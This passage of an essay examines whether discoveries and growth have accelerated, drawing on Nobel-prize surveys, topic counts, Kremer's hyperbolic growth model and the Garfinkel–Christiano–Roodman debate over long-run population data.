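Asking experts to compare discoveries directly avoids problems with citations. Collison and Nielsen (2018), in *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, asked scientists to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field. A physicist might choose between giant magnetoresistance, now used to read hard disks, and the Compton effect, a change in the wavelength of X-rays when they bounce off electrons. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often each decade's discoveries were chosen over those from other decades.

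New Things Under the Sun reports that physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics developed, and rated later decades lower. Chemists and medical researchers rated the second half of the twentieth century above the first, with no clear trend within that half.

The survey gives no sign that scientists automatically favour recent work. They compared discoveries from a fixed selection, so the result doesn't depend on which ones came to mind. But the discoveries differed in age. In 2018, one from 1925 was 93 years old and one from 1985 only 33, so the importance of the later one had had less time to become clear. Physicists also learn quantum mechanics as the foundation of their subject, which may make its discoveries seem more important. An equal-age version would compare what physicists in 1958 thought of work from 1925 with what physicists in 2018 thought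 of work from 1985.

The survey also can't show whether major discoveries became more frequent, because each field gets at most one prize a year, however many discoveries deserve one. The prizes measure the size of the winning discoveries, which New Things Under the Sun argues is still evidence about the pool they came from. The number of papers grew enormously between 1950 and 1980, and the best discovery from a larger pool should be more impressive. The prizes show no such improvement, which suggests that discoveries of a given size have become harder to make.

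Collison and Nielsen stopped their graph at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had yet won prizes. They thought the shortage was itself suggestive. Before the 1970s, about 90 per cent of the prizewinning papers had appeared in the twenty years before the award, but by 2015 the share was close to half.

A backlog could produce the same change. Suppose scientists in a field make two deserving discoveries every year, and the committee gives one prize a year, always to the oldest discovery still waiting. The winning discovery would be 10 years old after 20 years and 30 years old after 60, although discoveries are as frequent and important as ever. New Things Under the Sun doubts that the committee works like this, because some recent work still wins quickly. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won in 2020 for developing CRISPR gene editing less than ten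 years earlier. Their prize shows that the committee can make exceptions, but not how many equally good discoveries are waiting.

### Counting topics

Staša Milojević, an information scientist, measured the range of research without asking anyone what was important. According to New Things Under the Sun, she took phrases from the titles of scientific papers, drew random samples of 10,000 and counted the different topics in each sample. Because the samples were always the same size, growth in the number of papers could not inflate the count.

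The variety of topics in a fixed-size sample of papers rose for most of the twentieth century, but the rise slowed after the 1970s, then stopped and began to reverse slightly. Such a sample, like a rate per person, does not measure the total. Between 1999 and 2013, the number of different keywords that authors gave their papers kept growing, though more slowly than the number of papers, so science as a whole was still covering more topics each year.

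### What population and output can show

Estimates of world population and economic output go back much further than patents or Nobel prizes. They also require no decision about what counts as a milestone, since each person counts once whether they lived in 5000 BC or AD 2000. If population grew at an ever faster rate, that would be evidence of acceleration that did not depend on a compiler's interest in recent events.

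The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that it had. A larger population produces more ideas, better technology supports more people, and these people produce still more ideas. Such feedback can be written as

g = s · y^B

where g is the annual growth rate, y is the size of the population or economy, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential and the rate never changes. If B is greater than 0, growth speeds up as y increases, and y would become infinite after another 1/(B·g) years. With a growth rate of 3 per cent, that would take 33 years if B is 1 and 61 years if B is 0.55.

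Kremer's population data gave a value of about 1. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found a similar pattern in economist Bradford DeLong's estimates: growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy. Slate Star Codex's *1960* claimed that even an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods would have predicted infinite output around the early twenty-first century. If so, the predicted date would not depend on when the observer lived, which would be strong evidence against a perspective artifact.

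A rough check with population figures does not bear this out. When B is 1, an observer who knows that population grew by a factor of R over some period can expect it to become infinite after another

(length of the period) / (R − 1)

years. The table uses commonly cited estimates.

| Observer | Population then | Earlier estimate | Infinite population expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 170 million | 4 million in 10,000 BC | About 240 |
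| 1500 | 425 million | 170 million in AD 1 | About 2500 |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 425 million in 1500 | About 2036 |

Only the observer in 1960 gets a date close to Schmidhuber's. A projection from two estimates is crude, and output might grow differently from population, though probably not very differently before 1800. Until then, most people lived barely above subsistence, so growth in output was mostly growth in population, as Open Philanthropy explains in its account of David Roodman's research on long-run growth.

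The early estimates may also be too uncertain for such a test. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many researchers use, admitted that their early numbers were hypothetical.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, found very little evidence that growth had accelerated continuously since the start of agriculture. He thinks a single large change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. The better-grounded archaeological data were, if anything, slightly at odds with continuous acceleration. He also found that estimating an important part of Kremer's model from more recent data could remove its prediction of ever faster growth.

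In a detailed reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed about the early data and pointed out that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for AD 1 could change the conclusion. With the estimates in the table, average annual growth rises from 0.037 per cent before AD 1 to 0.061 per cent between then and 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million, growth instead slows from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent, and the date the observer in 1500 expects moves from about 2500 to about 3750.

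Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration. Growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are most reliable, and he argued that a model with separate periods of steady growth fits those centuries badly. He also thought the model needed too many adjustable numbers, because each period has its own growth rate. He distrusted population estimates based on radiocarbon dates as well, because people who change their way of life also change what they leave behind. Researchers can correct for the loss of old sites, but that doesn't show whether farmers left more datable material per person than hunters did.

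In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, when the more important question is whether it is greater than 0, since any positive value means that growth accelerates. Roodman's estimate of B for world output since 10,000 BC was about 0.55. But he agreed that the data were very poor and that acceleration might have come in bursts. When he fitted his model to the data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent chance of output being as high in 1820 as it actually was.

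This disagreement affects the older milestones much more than the recent ones. Both sides accept that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution but disagree about whether this continued a much older trend. At least some of the acceleration on milestone lists therefore has independent support. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the fit with long-run acceleration reasonable but ambiguous, which seems about right given how much one uncertain estimate can change the result.

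The more recent figures do not show that the acceleration has continued, either. Huebner notes that the growth rate of world population peaked in 1963 and then declined. Population kept growing, so a constant number of milestones per person would still have meant more milestones each year, but the feedback Kremer described no longer raised the growth rate.

Measures of output can also miss the kinds of change that milestone lists try to record. AI Impacts used a version of DeLong's estimates that ignores improvements in the variety of goods. In that version, producing more grain and cloth would count as growth, but the benefit of entirely new goods, such as antibiotics or telephones, would be largely missing.
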